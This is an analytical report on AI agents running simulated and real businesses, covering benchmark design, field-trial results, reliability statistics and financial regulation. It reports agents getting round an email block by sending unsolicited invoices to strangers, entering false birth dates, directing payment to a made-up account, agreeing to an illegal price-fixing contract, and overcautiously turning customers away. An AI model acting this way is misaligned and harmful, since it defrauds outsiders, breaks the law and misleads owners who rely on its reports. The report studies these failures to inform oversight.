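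Even if that defence is right, a company relying on it would have to be sure that its agent could always tell a simulation from real life, and a chain of emails and a bank balance look much the same in both. Models running real businesses have already sent false invoices to real people.

### What the bank balance leaves out

A simulated bank balance goes up by the same amount whether the agent saves $100 through careful buying or by lying. Misconduct usually brings in money at once and costs money later, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. If the simulator doesn't model those later losses, the balance includes only the immediate gain.

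Suppose an agent's lies and unpaid refunds add $2,000 to the balance but carry a 5% chance of a $100,000 lawsuit. The expected cost of the lawsuit is $5,000, so the owner is $3,000 worse off on average, yet the benchmark shows a $2,000 gain. Selecting models by that score would favour those most willing to take such risks, provided they took them competently.

Ordinary accounting can fix part of the problem. A simulator could subtract the agent's debts from its final balance, including promised refunds and unpaid bills for goods it received. The simulator's records already include both amounts. Customers' deposits should never count as the company's own cash.

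Lying and forming cartels don't appear as costs in a company's accounts, so a benchmark would have to report them separately. Alongside the survival rate, it could give the share of runs that survived without a serious breach. If eight companies in ten survive, but three of those eight did so by spending customers' deposits, that share is 50%. If the benchmark instead deducted a fixed fine from the score, a profitable enough agent could treat the fine as a business expense.

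To test whether misconduct comes from the instruction to maximise cash or from financial distress, researchers could run the same model under four conditions, combining two instructions (maximise cash at any cost, or run the business lawfully) with two starting positions (comfortable, or a few weeks from bankruptcy). Detecting a rise in misconduct from 30% of runs to 60% would take about 42 runs per condition, or 168 in all. At Andon Labs' reported cost of $104 a run for GPT-6 Sol, the experiment would cost about $17,500. With Opus 5.5, at $476 a run, it would cost about $80,000.

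An experiment to test whether agents deceive others to protect a struggling company's finances would need someone for them to mislead, such as a lender who asks about next month's cash. It would also need to give the agents an honest way to avoid bankruptcy, because an agent that can choose only between fraud and bankruptcy shows very little about what it prefers. CoffeeBench might suit this experiment because its six firms trade with one another, so a missed payment by one can leave another short of cash.

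## What happened when models ran businesses with real money?

Nearly all the businesses lost money. The exception was a small group of vending machines in Anthropic's offices, which lost money in early 2025 but had few loss-making weeks by the end of the year. A shop and a café that both opened in April 2026 were still losing money that autumn. In three trials lasting one to three days each, 23 online businesses took in a total of $826, and none made a profit.

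| Trial | Model | Opening money | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase (2025) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | About a month | Lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | – | Several months | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Andon Market, San Francisco (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 | 5 months | $60,000 left |
| Andon Café, Stockholm (2026) | Gemini, then GPT | $21,000 | 7 months | No profit |
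| One iPhone app (July 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | $350 | 24 hours | No new revenue |
| Seven start-ups (September 2026) | Seven models | $300 each | 72 hours | No revenue |
| MMM-Bench (December 2026) | Three models | $1,000 each | 77 hours | All 15 businesses lost money |

### The fridge that sold tungsten

The first shop was a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an agent nicknamed Claudius ran it for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff, over Slack. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

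Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without the agent's knowledge, also played the wholesaler. The customers and goods were real, but the agent's emails never reached an outside supplier.

Most of the reported mistakes involved pricing. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and the agent quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of cubes and sold them at a loss. The agent also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. On a drink that costs $2 and sells for $3, that discount removes three-quarters of the profit. When an employee pointed this out, the agent agreed and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

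The agent also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On the morning of 1 April 2025 it said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer, and it returned to normal only after realising it was April Fool's Day. Anthropic couldn't fully explain the episode, which resembles the breakdowns in the first Vending-Bench.

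### Why the second phase did better

Anthropic's December report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase in which newer models replaced Sonnet 3.7 and the agent got new instructions and better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. A second agent became its chief executive, and a third designed T-shirts and other merchandise. The business opened vending machines in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

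So many things changed at once that nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the models. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was a procedure that made the agent check the cost and delivery time before quoting a price. This is plausible, since a written routine also rescued Gemini 3.5 Flash in the EnterpriseArena experiments by Lu and colleagues. But the customers, who were Anthropic's staff, had also grown tired of haggling, which would have raised margins even if the agent had not improved.

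The chief executive agent probably helped least. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started running, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, so it tended to make the same mistakes.

One of its messages also lists a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20, and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, when the gap should be $12,350.80. A $64 error hardly matters to a vending business, but it is a good reason to use ordinary code for a company's arithmetic.

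The agents still needed human supervision. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee stepped in. The shopkeeper agent offered another employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Even in the most successful business in these trials, Anthropic gave the agent no way to pay for anything, so that a person would check every purchase.

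Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the agent in their newsroom, where they talked it into giving away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### A shop with a three-year lease

Andon Labs moved on to a retail shop in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The shop sells books, candles, prints and games.

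Luna's profit forecast was too optimistic. Less than two weeks after the shop opened, Luna predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders thought that unlikely, and by mid-August the shop had made sales but no profit. In September, a reporter from the news site SFGATE, quoted by Slashdot, found that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

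A fall of $40,000 in five months is an average burn rate of $8,000 a month. At that rate, the remaining $60,000 would last seven and a half months, until spring 2027, with about two years left on the lease. The burn rate may have fallen since then, because a new shop pays for its fittings and first stock upfront.

The balance may also leave out some costs. Two full-time clerks at $20 an hour would cost nearly $7,000 a month, which leaves very little for rent on a busy shopping street, let alone stock. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so it may be covering part of the wages. If so, the shop's losses are larger than the fall in Luna's balance.

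Accounts also differ on how much of the shop Luna runs. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day and consults its human "Board" only when it gets stuck. A clerk told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that "it's almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps asking him to remove an electrical cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster. He still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

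Luna needed human help with the shop's first dismissal. It had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna gave warnings and arranged training but took no contractual action. Stan reports that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

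### Eggs for a café with no stove

The Stockholm café opened the same month with a budget of just over $21,000. Google's Gemini ran it under the name Mona, and human baristas made the coffee. The café started well, with more than $4,000 in revenue in its first 14 days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. A start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Another customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away.

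That second deal worked a little like a loan, because the café got the cash immediately and owed 300 coffees, sold at about $3.17 each. It is the closest any of these agents came to raising outside money.

In May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Much of the spending was on one-time set-up costs. The agent's first list of tasks included a $13,000 deposit. If the café paid this from its budget and can get it back, most of the missing money has not been lost. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026), a summary of a talk by Andon Labs, reports that Gemini lost about $6,000 over several months, which would fit this explanation.

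Gemini still ordered supplies poorly. It bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, according to Andon Labs, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. On some days the agent bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

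Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the model's limited context window, which means that old orders eventually drop out of the text the model can process. That could explain why the agent bought the same thing twice, but not why it bought eggs without checking what equipment the kitchen had.

Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with a GPT model. ZenML describes the new manager as much harder to exploit, rarely agreeing to absurd requests such as a 99% discount, which Gemini had often accepted. But GPT also turned down an influencer with 17,000 followers who offered publicity in return for free items. It used circular reasoning to defend the café's opening hours, saying that sales were highest when the café was open. The two models' results aren't comparable, because Gemini benefited from the publicity around the café's opening.

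By November the café had few customers left. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of them the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in. The café would still have lost money on those days with a free model, because nine sales at $7 each bring in $63, while a barista who earns $20 an hour costs $160 for an eight-hour day.

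Andon Labs also points to high rent and staff wages at both businesses, and expects better models to make them profitable, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese account of its plans. It may be right about the costs. Many shops and cafés with human managers also lose money in their first year, and without a similar human-run business for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the losses came from Luna's or Mona's mistakes and how much from a bad location or a weak idea.

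### One app for 24 hours

The shorter trials were cheaper and gave the agents more freedom. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* covers one day in July 2026, when the model ran GutCheck, an iPhone app with 61 users. The agent had $350, an email account, full control of a computer and instructions to grow the business as much as possible.

It ended the day with $250.50, 66 users and no new revenue. The missing $99.50 is what it paid for a campaign to have 50 people test the app, with an incentive to buy it. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, and the other $350 or so is presumably the cost of running the model.

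The agent spent much of the day on problems that a simulator doesn't have. Websites blocked it as a bot, and it couldn't log in properly to advertising accounts. One of its payment cards didn't work because of a fault that Bottleneck Labs had missed, and the login for another had expired. Then the web browser used up the computer's memory and froze everything for three hours, an eighth of the run. The agent did succeed with the founder of a patients' group, who allowed it to advertise on the group's forum and agreed to post the message himself when the site blocked it.

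In the last 12 hours, the agent changed the app's price six times and finally made it free. Bottleneck Labs calls this panic, but it could equally be a sensible response to the instructions, since a free app attracts more users and nobody had asked for a profit. The agent still had most of its cash, so the pressure came from the deadline, not the risk of bankruptcy.

### Invoices for nothing

In the follow-up, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. The only income was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Their advertisements appeared 76 times, and 11 real people visited their sites.

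Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked public software projects for faults. It emailed free reports to the projects' owners until its email providers blocked it. The payment company Stripe automatically emails invoices to customers, so Qwen then used invoices to get around the block. It sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each and $12,350 in all, to people who had ordered nothing. Grok 4.5 also billed strangers, for a total of $81, which brings the combined amount to $12,431.

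Qwen 3.8 considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but classified it as a legitimate sales action. Bottleneck Labs halted both runs and voided the invoices after people complained about spam. If a bookkeeper had recorded these invoices as sales, Qwen's company would have shown a profit of about $12,000 without receiving any cash. An owner who checks only the revenue an agent reports could miss that no cash came in.

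Almost all of the other agents chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and Muse, Meta's model, slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

The agents spent about $360 of their $2,100, but running the models cost another $2,800, or $400 per business. If each agent had paid for its own model from its $300, the average business would have gone bankrupt before the trial ended.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

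MMM-Bench, which Andon Labs published on 5 December 2026, used newer models and stricter rules. Each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards, Stripe and a web browser. Faisal reports that the agents couldn't send sales pitches to strangers, which ruled out the kind of spam Bottleneck Labs had seen. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

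All 15 businesses lost money. The table adds up each model's results from Andon Labs' page. The spending column is each model's total loss plus its revenue.

| Model (December 2026) | Businesses with a sale | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4 of 5 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 of 5 | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 |

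GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. According to Faisal, it wouldn't agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses, and it asked people for help 21 times even though the rules allowed no human help. It also read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away.

Claude Fable 5.2 found real customers. It sold energy reports that builders need for permits, and funeral programmes at short notice. The funeral business had the highest revenue of all 15 businesses, at $338, but also the biggest loss, at $503.

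Fable's main problem was the cost of finding customers. All 12 sales in the trial came through Google ads, and only 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, Fable would have taken in about $1,640, nearly as much as it spent. If we ignore the cost of fulfilling the extra orders, its average loss would have been $14, and it would have ranked first.

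Gemini 4 Neon needed the least help, but twice entered false birth dates on forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date.

The ranking is only partly reliable. Welch's t-test, which allows for the different spread of each model's results, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the gap between Astra and Neon. The p-value is 0.24 for Fable and Astra and about 0.5 for Fable and Neon, so Fable's place in the middle could easily be due to chance. The losses also exclude the cost of running the models, and including it might change the order.

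### Would doing nothing have won?

An agent that spent nothing would have finished with its full $1,000 and beaten all 15 businesses, including Astra's. Faisal quotes Andon Labs' verdict that Astra won by calculating that "doing nothing was the most profitable strategy", though Astra still spent $447.

Few new businesses make a profit in three days. Suppose a business spends $300 on a website and advertising in its first three days and earns $20 a day after that. It ranks below an idle account at the end of the trial, but it breaks even 15 days later and is nearly $7,000 ahead after a year. It gets the same score as a business that wasted $300, so a model that understands the rules should invest only if the money will come back within 77 hours.

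The 50-day version of CEO-Bench has the same weakness, and a longer trial would do more to fix it than a larger one. If a longer trial isn't possible, Andon Labs could give each business credit for repeat orders and for customers it could win again at a lower cost. It could at least publish the do-nothing score of zero beside the others, so that readers don't treat first place as a success.

Trials this short are much better at showing how a model behaves. Qwen 3.8 started billing strangers in less than three days, and one such run is enough to establish that a model might do this. A short run can also show whether an agent can open an account, find a paying customer and deliver an order, and Fable did all three.

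These trials did not test whether an agent can keep a company from running out of money. The average MMM-Bench business lost $183 in 77 hours, and at that rate its remaining $817 would have lasted another two weeks. Only the funeral business was on course to run out of money within the next 77 hours. None of the field trials required an agent to raise money from investors or lenders, or to keep a company going through months of cash shortage, so the central problem in EnterpriseArena has not been tested with real money.

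### Real failures and simulated ones

Forgetting is the clearest failure seen in both the simulators and the real businesses. Luna lost its own attendance policy, and Mona forgot what it had ordered. Agents in the simulators similarly relied on old balances and bought stock they already had. Agents also chose to wait when they could have acted, both in Bottleneck Labs' trial, where there were long sleeps, and at the simulated lender, where GPT-5.4 passed in nearly every month.

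The AI agents that run a set of radio stations for Andon Labs showed a related weakness, spending their income too quickly to build up a reserve. ZenML reports that the agents won sponsorship deals but spent the money on songs as soon as it arrived, so daily costs followed daily revenue.

Other failures appeared mainly when agents ran real businesses. Customers kept asking the agents for discounts, and the early Claude models and Gemini often gave in. The simulated customers in CEO-Bench follow fixed formulas, so an agent's tendency to please people matters much less there. Simulated tools also usually work, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol spent much of its day trying to pay for things and get past bot checks.

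But the biggest difference is demand. In Vending-Bench 2, customers come to the machine whether or not the agent advertises, and GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average of $15,515 on Andon Labs' September leaderboard. In MMM-Bench, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had to attract its own customers and sold nothing, partly because it turned some of them away. The vending machines in Anthropic's offices support this explanation, because they also had a steady supply of customers nearby and are the only real business here that became profitable. A high score in a simulator may show that an agent can serve existing demand, but it is weak evidence that the agent can create demand.

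Andon Labs has tried to combine real and simulated tests. It copies a real business's records and history into a simulation that continues from a chosen moment, so it can run the same situation many times with different models. The real history makes it harder for an agent to notice that it is in a simulation, though ZenML cautions that this may work for only the first few exchanges.

### Longer records

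The shop and the café have the longest records of the staffed businesses, but their published figures lack detail. SFGATE could report Luna's balance because the shop displays its sales on screens, and the Stockholm figures became public through news reports. These are useful outside checks, but not audits. Proper accounts would list rent, wages, model fees and deposits separately and show which of them Andon Labs pays.

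More businesses of this kind are likely to follow, because in September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion, the software it uses to run its own businesses, to outside users through a waiting list. In the shop and café, a lead agent acts as chief executive, and agents under it handle purchasing, customers and deliveries (Fortune, 2026). Outside users could try the same arrangement in businesses with steadier demand, and they would have their own reasons to keep honest accounts.

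Luna's shop may provide the first useful evidence of how a model handles a cash shortage in a real business. If the shop's balance keeps falling by $8,000 a month, Luna will have about three months of cash left at the start of February 2027. It could then cut orders, shorten the opening hours or ask its Board for more money. The result will be much more informative if Andon Labs decides beforehand whether it would agree to provide more money.

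## What would have to be shown before a company could rely on such an agent?

A company that wants to rely on an agent's benchmark score needs evidence for four claims:

1. The score measures good financial management.
2. The agent would do as well in new runs.
3. It would do as well in another economy and another company.
4. The remaining risk is acceptable for the authority the agent will have.

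No published test supports all four. Han and colleagues call their EnterpriseArena findings "diagnostic signals of current limitations" and warn that people could mistake a strong score for proof that an agent is ready for real financial work.

### Does the score measure good management?

A benchmark has *construct validity* if its scores are good evidence of the ability it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. It found that 53% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, 32% compared their results with a human baseline, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The company simulators came later and are more realistic than most of those benchmarks, but their makers also tend to rank models without testing whether the differences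 in score could be due to chance.

Tests of agents can also mislead because an agent may complete a task without having the ability being tested, or the scoring may count a failure as a success. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found each of these problems in seven of them. One was τ-bench, a customer service test. Some of its airline requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes if it leaves the booking alone. An agent that returned nothing scored 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o.

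Developers of company simulators could guard against this by publishing the scores of two simple programs, one that does nothing and one that only exploits the scoring formula. In EnterpriseArena, the first would do badly, because companies that raised no money went bankrupt, but the second could raise its score by taking out a large loan near the end. In MMM-Bench, an idle account would have come first. CEO-Bench reports a rule-based baseline but no idle one, and an idle company would have beaten the best runs of 13 of the 16 models if its basic costs were below about $1,270 a day.

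Another check is whether tests of the same ability agree. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores on tests of one ability should rise and fall together (*convergent validity*) and track scores on tests of other abilities less closely (*discriminant validity*).

The company simulators sometimes rank the same models differently. Claude Opus 4.8 finished far ahead of Opus 4.7 in CEO-Bench but earned less in Vending-Bench 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro survived more often than GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 in the March EnterpriseArena results, but it went bankrupt in two of its three YC-Bench runs, while the other two models never did. Some of these reversals could be luck, since there were so few runs. CEO-Bench may also partly measure programming skill, since its agents act by writing Python. To find out, someone would have to run the same dozen models through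 several simulators and a coding test. Until then, a high score is mainly evidence that a model is good at that particular simulator.

Benchmark makers can at least disclose their benchmarks' weaknesses. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published scientific models, assesses itself against Zhu and colleagues' checklist and lists the lack of a human baseline as its main gap. A separate agent computes the scores on data that the tested agent can't access, and another checks each run for cheating.

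### Would the result recur in new runs?

Suppose an agent goes bankrupt in a fraction p of all runs. The probability that it survives n independent runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean record would occur less than one time in 20. The table also shows the cost, assuming $265 a run, which is what Claude Fable 5's best CEO-Bench run cost in model fees.

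| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | $795 |
| 5 | 45% | $1,325 |
| 20 | 14% | $5,300 |
| 50 | 5.8% | $13,250 |
| 100 | 3.0% | $26,500 |
| 299 | 1.0% | $79,235 |

Three models in the July CEO-Bench results never went bankrupt, but each was run only three times, so their true failure rates could be as high as 63%. Showing that a model's failure rate is below 1% takes about 299 runs with no bankruptcies. If one run ends in bankruptcy, the number needed rises to 473, which would cost about $125,000. That is a lot for a university group but not for a company about to entrust an agent with $15M.

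Even 1% applies only to a run of 500 days. Over five years the risk would be nearly 4%, assuming it stays constant.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent samples of the conditions the agent might face, but runs that share a simulated market are not. Suppose a strategy survives in four out of five equally likely markets and always fails in the fifth. If researchers use a single seed, and therefore a single market, for all 299 runs, they have an 80% chance of picking a market where the strategy works. Every run then succeeds, and the formula gives a failure rate of 1% or less when the true rate is 20%.

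Every model run in CEO-Bench's main results used seed 42. Using a different seed for each run would fix this without increasing model fees.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency directly by giving agents each task five times. Its score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. By this measure, Qwen3.5-9B scores 0.36 for surviving four of its five EnterpriseArena runs, while GPT-5.4 scores 1 for going bankrupt in all five, so consistency is worth having only in an agent that usually succeeds.

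The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer service and general assistant tasks. Accuracy improved much faster than reliability. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. An owner is unlikely to word instructions exactly as a benchmark does, so a company should test several wordings. But these tasks are much shorter than running a company, and stronger models have appeared since.

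### What a failed test can't rule out

A bad score is also limited evidence, because it comes from testing one model in one harness on one date. A new harness or a better routine can change the result, as a written procedure did for Gemini 3.5 Flash at the simulated lender.

But a fix also has to be tested. Even with the procedure, Flash failed in three of 20 runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 34%.

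Adding a human approver is the most obvious fix, and it would stop many bad payments and loans. But it would have done little for GPT-5.4 at the simulated lender, where the main problem was inaction. The agent took no action in 99% of its months, so an approver would have had almost nothing to reject.

A short program could cover this gap by alerting a person whenever the runway drops below a year. In the GPT-5.4 run that Han and colleagues describe, cash fell from $34.4M to $1.9M between months 27 and 34, or about $4.6M a month. If cash fell steadily, the alert would have gone off with more than $25M still in the bank.

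Once the provider replaces the model, a company can learn much less from earlier scores, whether good or bad. The new model may be better on average and still fail in new ways. Repeating 299 runs for each of six model changes a year would cost about $475,000 in total, so most companies would need a smaller set of tests to rerun each time.

### Would it hold in another economy or company?

Han and colleagues disguise the dates in EnterpriseArena with labels such as "Jan 2xx0", but every run uses the same economic history. They warn that developers could fit agents too closely to the simulator's rules, such as the rule that ignores the size of a funding request.

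Researchers could test for this by changing one condition at a time. They could start the lender just before the 2008 financial crisis, double the delay before money arrives, or close the funding market for a year. If the agent fails under only one of these changes, a company can judge whether it is likely to face that condition.

A company can also test an agent on the company's old accounts, revealing them one month at a time. Bank regulators call this out-of-time testing when the data come from a period that the model's developers didn't use. It works less well for language models, whose training data may describe the period.

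A trial on live records avoids that problem. The agent reads the company's real books each week, forecasts the cash balance and writes down what it would do, but it can't move any money. After a year the company has 52 forecasts to compare with the actual balances and with its finance team's own forecasts. If each forecast covers the next 13 weeks, consecutive forecasts mostly overlap, and the year contains only four separate 13-week periods. One-week forecasts would give more independent evidence, though about an easier task.

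Such a trial can't show whether investors would agree to the agent's requests or how the agent would handle the results of its own decisions. Field trials with real money haven't provided the missing evidence, because none has required an agent to raise funds.

Conditions could also change if other companies adopt similar agents. PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026) reports a warning from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, about herd behaviour among agents with similar models and goals. If thousands of agents delay payments on the same day to save cash, each company's customers pay late just as it is trying to build a reserve. In EnterpriseArena, a company's odds of getting money don't depend on how many others are seeking it.

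### How much authority, on what evidence?

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for one. Four levels of authority make sense for a finance agent.

| Authority | What the agent does | Evidence the company needs |
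|---|---|---|
| Advice | Forecasts cash and warns of shortages | Forecasts at least as good as the finance team's over several months |
| Drafting | Prepares payments, accounts and funding requests for approval | The agent's error rate on the company's own records, and the share of errors that approvers catch |
| Payments within limits | Pays known suppliers up to a cap | A long record of correct drafts, and proof that the agent can't get round the cap |
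| Full authority | Borrows, sells shares and pays any amount | Hundreds of runs across varied economies, and years of supervised use |

When an agent drafts payments for a person to approve, the result depends as much on the approver as on the agent. Suppose an agent drafts 500 payments a month and gets 10 of them wrong. An approver who catches nine of the errors lets one bad payment through. If the approver stops reading closely because nearly every draft is fine, and catches only half the errors, five get through. The company can measure how many errors the approver catches by planting a few false invoices among the drafts.

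An approver who can't read every draft will want the agent to flag the doubtful ones. For that, the agent's confidence must tend to be lower on the drafts it gets wrong, as well as accurate on average. An agent that gets 80% of its drafts right and reports 80% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which drafts to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had become better calibrated, but that their ability to tell their own successes from their failures had improved in customer service and not in the general assistant tasks.

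A payment limit caps the company's possible loss, so the company can rely on an agent it is less sure about. If the bank blocks anything above $10,000 a day and a person checks the account every five days, the agent can lose at most $50,000 before someone notices. Limits are especially useful because wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation that Rabanser and colleagues found in customer service. The bank has to enforce the limit, since an agent can forget or reinterpret an instruction. The limit must also cover every route out of the company, because an agent may use one that was left open, as Qwen 3.8 did when it got around a block on its email by sending invoices.

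Full authority has no such ceiling, so the company has to decide what risk of bankruptcy it would accept. Suppose an agent saves $300,000 a year in salaries and a bankruptcy would cost the owners $15M. The owners break even if the agent adds two percentage points to the yearly risk of bankruptcy. Demonstrating a total risk below 2% would take 149 one-year runs in varied conditions without a bankruptcy. Lenders, staff and customers also lose money in a bankruptcy, so the acceptable risk is lower than the owners' break-even point.

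Companies normally limit fraud and error by having one employee add a supplier to the system, another approve the invoice and a third release the payment. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) points out that an agent with access to email, purchasing and payments can combine all these controls in a single identity. A false invoice that fools the agent once could then be paid.

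Splitting the work between two agents helps only if they make different mistakes. If each independently misses 10% of bad invoices, both miss 1%, but if they miss the same ones, both miss 10%. *How Fast Can an Agent-Run Company Grow?* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with an AI co-author, gives a fictional example. A firm's agents copy a faulty accounting template from a published guide and then write their tests from the same guide, so the tests pass. Comparing the accounts with tax returns or bank statements would be more likely to catch the error, because those records don't come from the guide.

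### What companies allow now

Most companies that use AI in finance seem to use it for advice or drafting. PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026) reports that 80% of finance teams use generative AI to manage cash flow, up from 16% a year earlier. Only 5% use agents for it, about the same as the 6% in 2025. The increase in generative AI use is so large that a change in the question or the sample may explain part of it.

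In an earlier survey, PYMNTS (2025) found that 12% of finance chiefs at large companies were using or piloting agents in July 2025. Of these adopters, 43% would give agents moderate access to company systems with human approval, and none would allow substantial or full autonomy. They used agents first for planning and reporting, and less often for treasury work, which includes managing cash and borrowing. These answers are more than a year old, and agents have improved a great deal since.

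Other surveys give very different figures for adoption:

- Oliver Wyman Forum's *The CFO Agenda 2026*, from a survey with the New York Stock Exchange: 8% have deployed AI-assisted tools or autonomous agents at scale in finance, and 74% are still planning or piloting AI for key finance activities.
- CTMfile, a treasury news site, reporting another survey: 22% of companies use agents, and 18% of respondents use them in their own treasury or finance department.
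- WICPA's *Most midsized companies now use AI for financial planning, survey finds* (2026), on 431 finance leaders: 34% have fully integrated agents into financial planning and analysis.

The gap between 5% and 34% is partly because the surveys ask about different work, and an agent can analyse a budget without permission to spend it. The surveys also cover companies of different sizes, and respondents may use "agent" to mean anything from a chatbot to an automated payment system.

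Most of these figures come from trade publishers and consultants. The best official source is a survey of finance executives that two regional Federal Reserve banks run with Duke University. Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026) uses 603 responses from that survey and 145 from related surveys. It reports that 80% of firms will invest in AI during 2026, though a firm can invest heavily in AI without letting it approve any payments.

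### What regulators and company law require

Banks have long had to manage the risk that a quantitative model is wrong, but the main American guidance on this doesn't cover agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but says banks should still use their existing risk management to choose suitable controls.

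The guidance has little direct force. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30B in assets, while EnterpriseArena's lender starts with about $65M in cash and loans. Supervisors don't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, announced a plan to request information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

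Its principles would still suit a company considering a finance agent. The company would validate the agent before first use, compare its forecasts with what happened, and limit its use if it had to start before validation was finished. It would also appoint independent experts with enough authority to force changes. A model bought from a vendor needs the same checks, even if the vendor won't reveal how it works.

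British supervisors, by contrast, discuss AI under their general principles for model risk. The Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025) describes meetings with 21 firms about applying those principles, which the bank supervisor expects firms to follow. At a separate set of meetings, most firms saw no need yet for detailed AI rules, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), though firms that already use AI have an interest in giving that answer. Breeden and Woods of the Bank of England wrote to the finance minister that risk management needs to evolve as firms deploy more complex AI.

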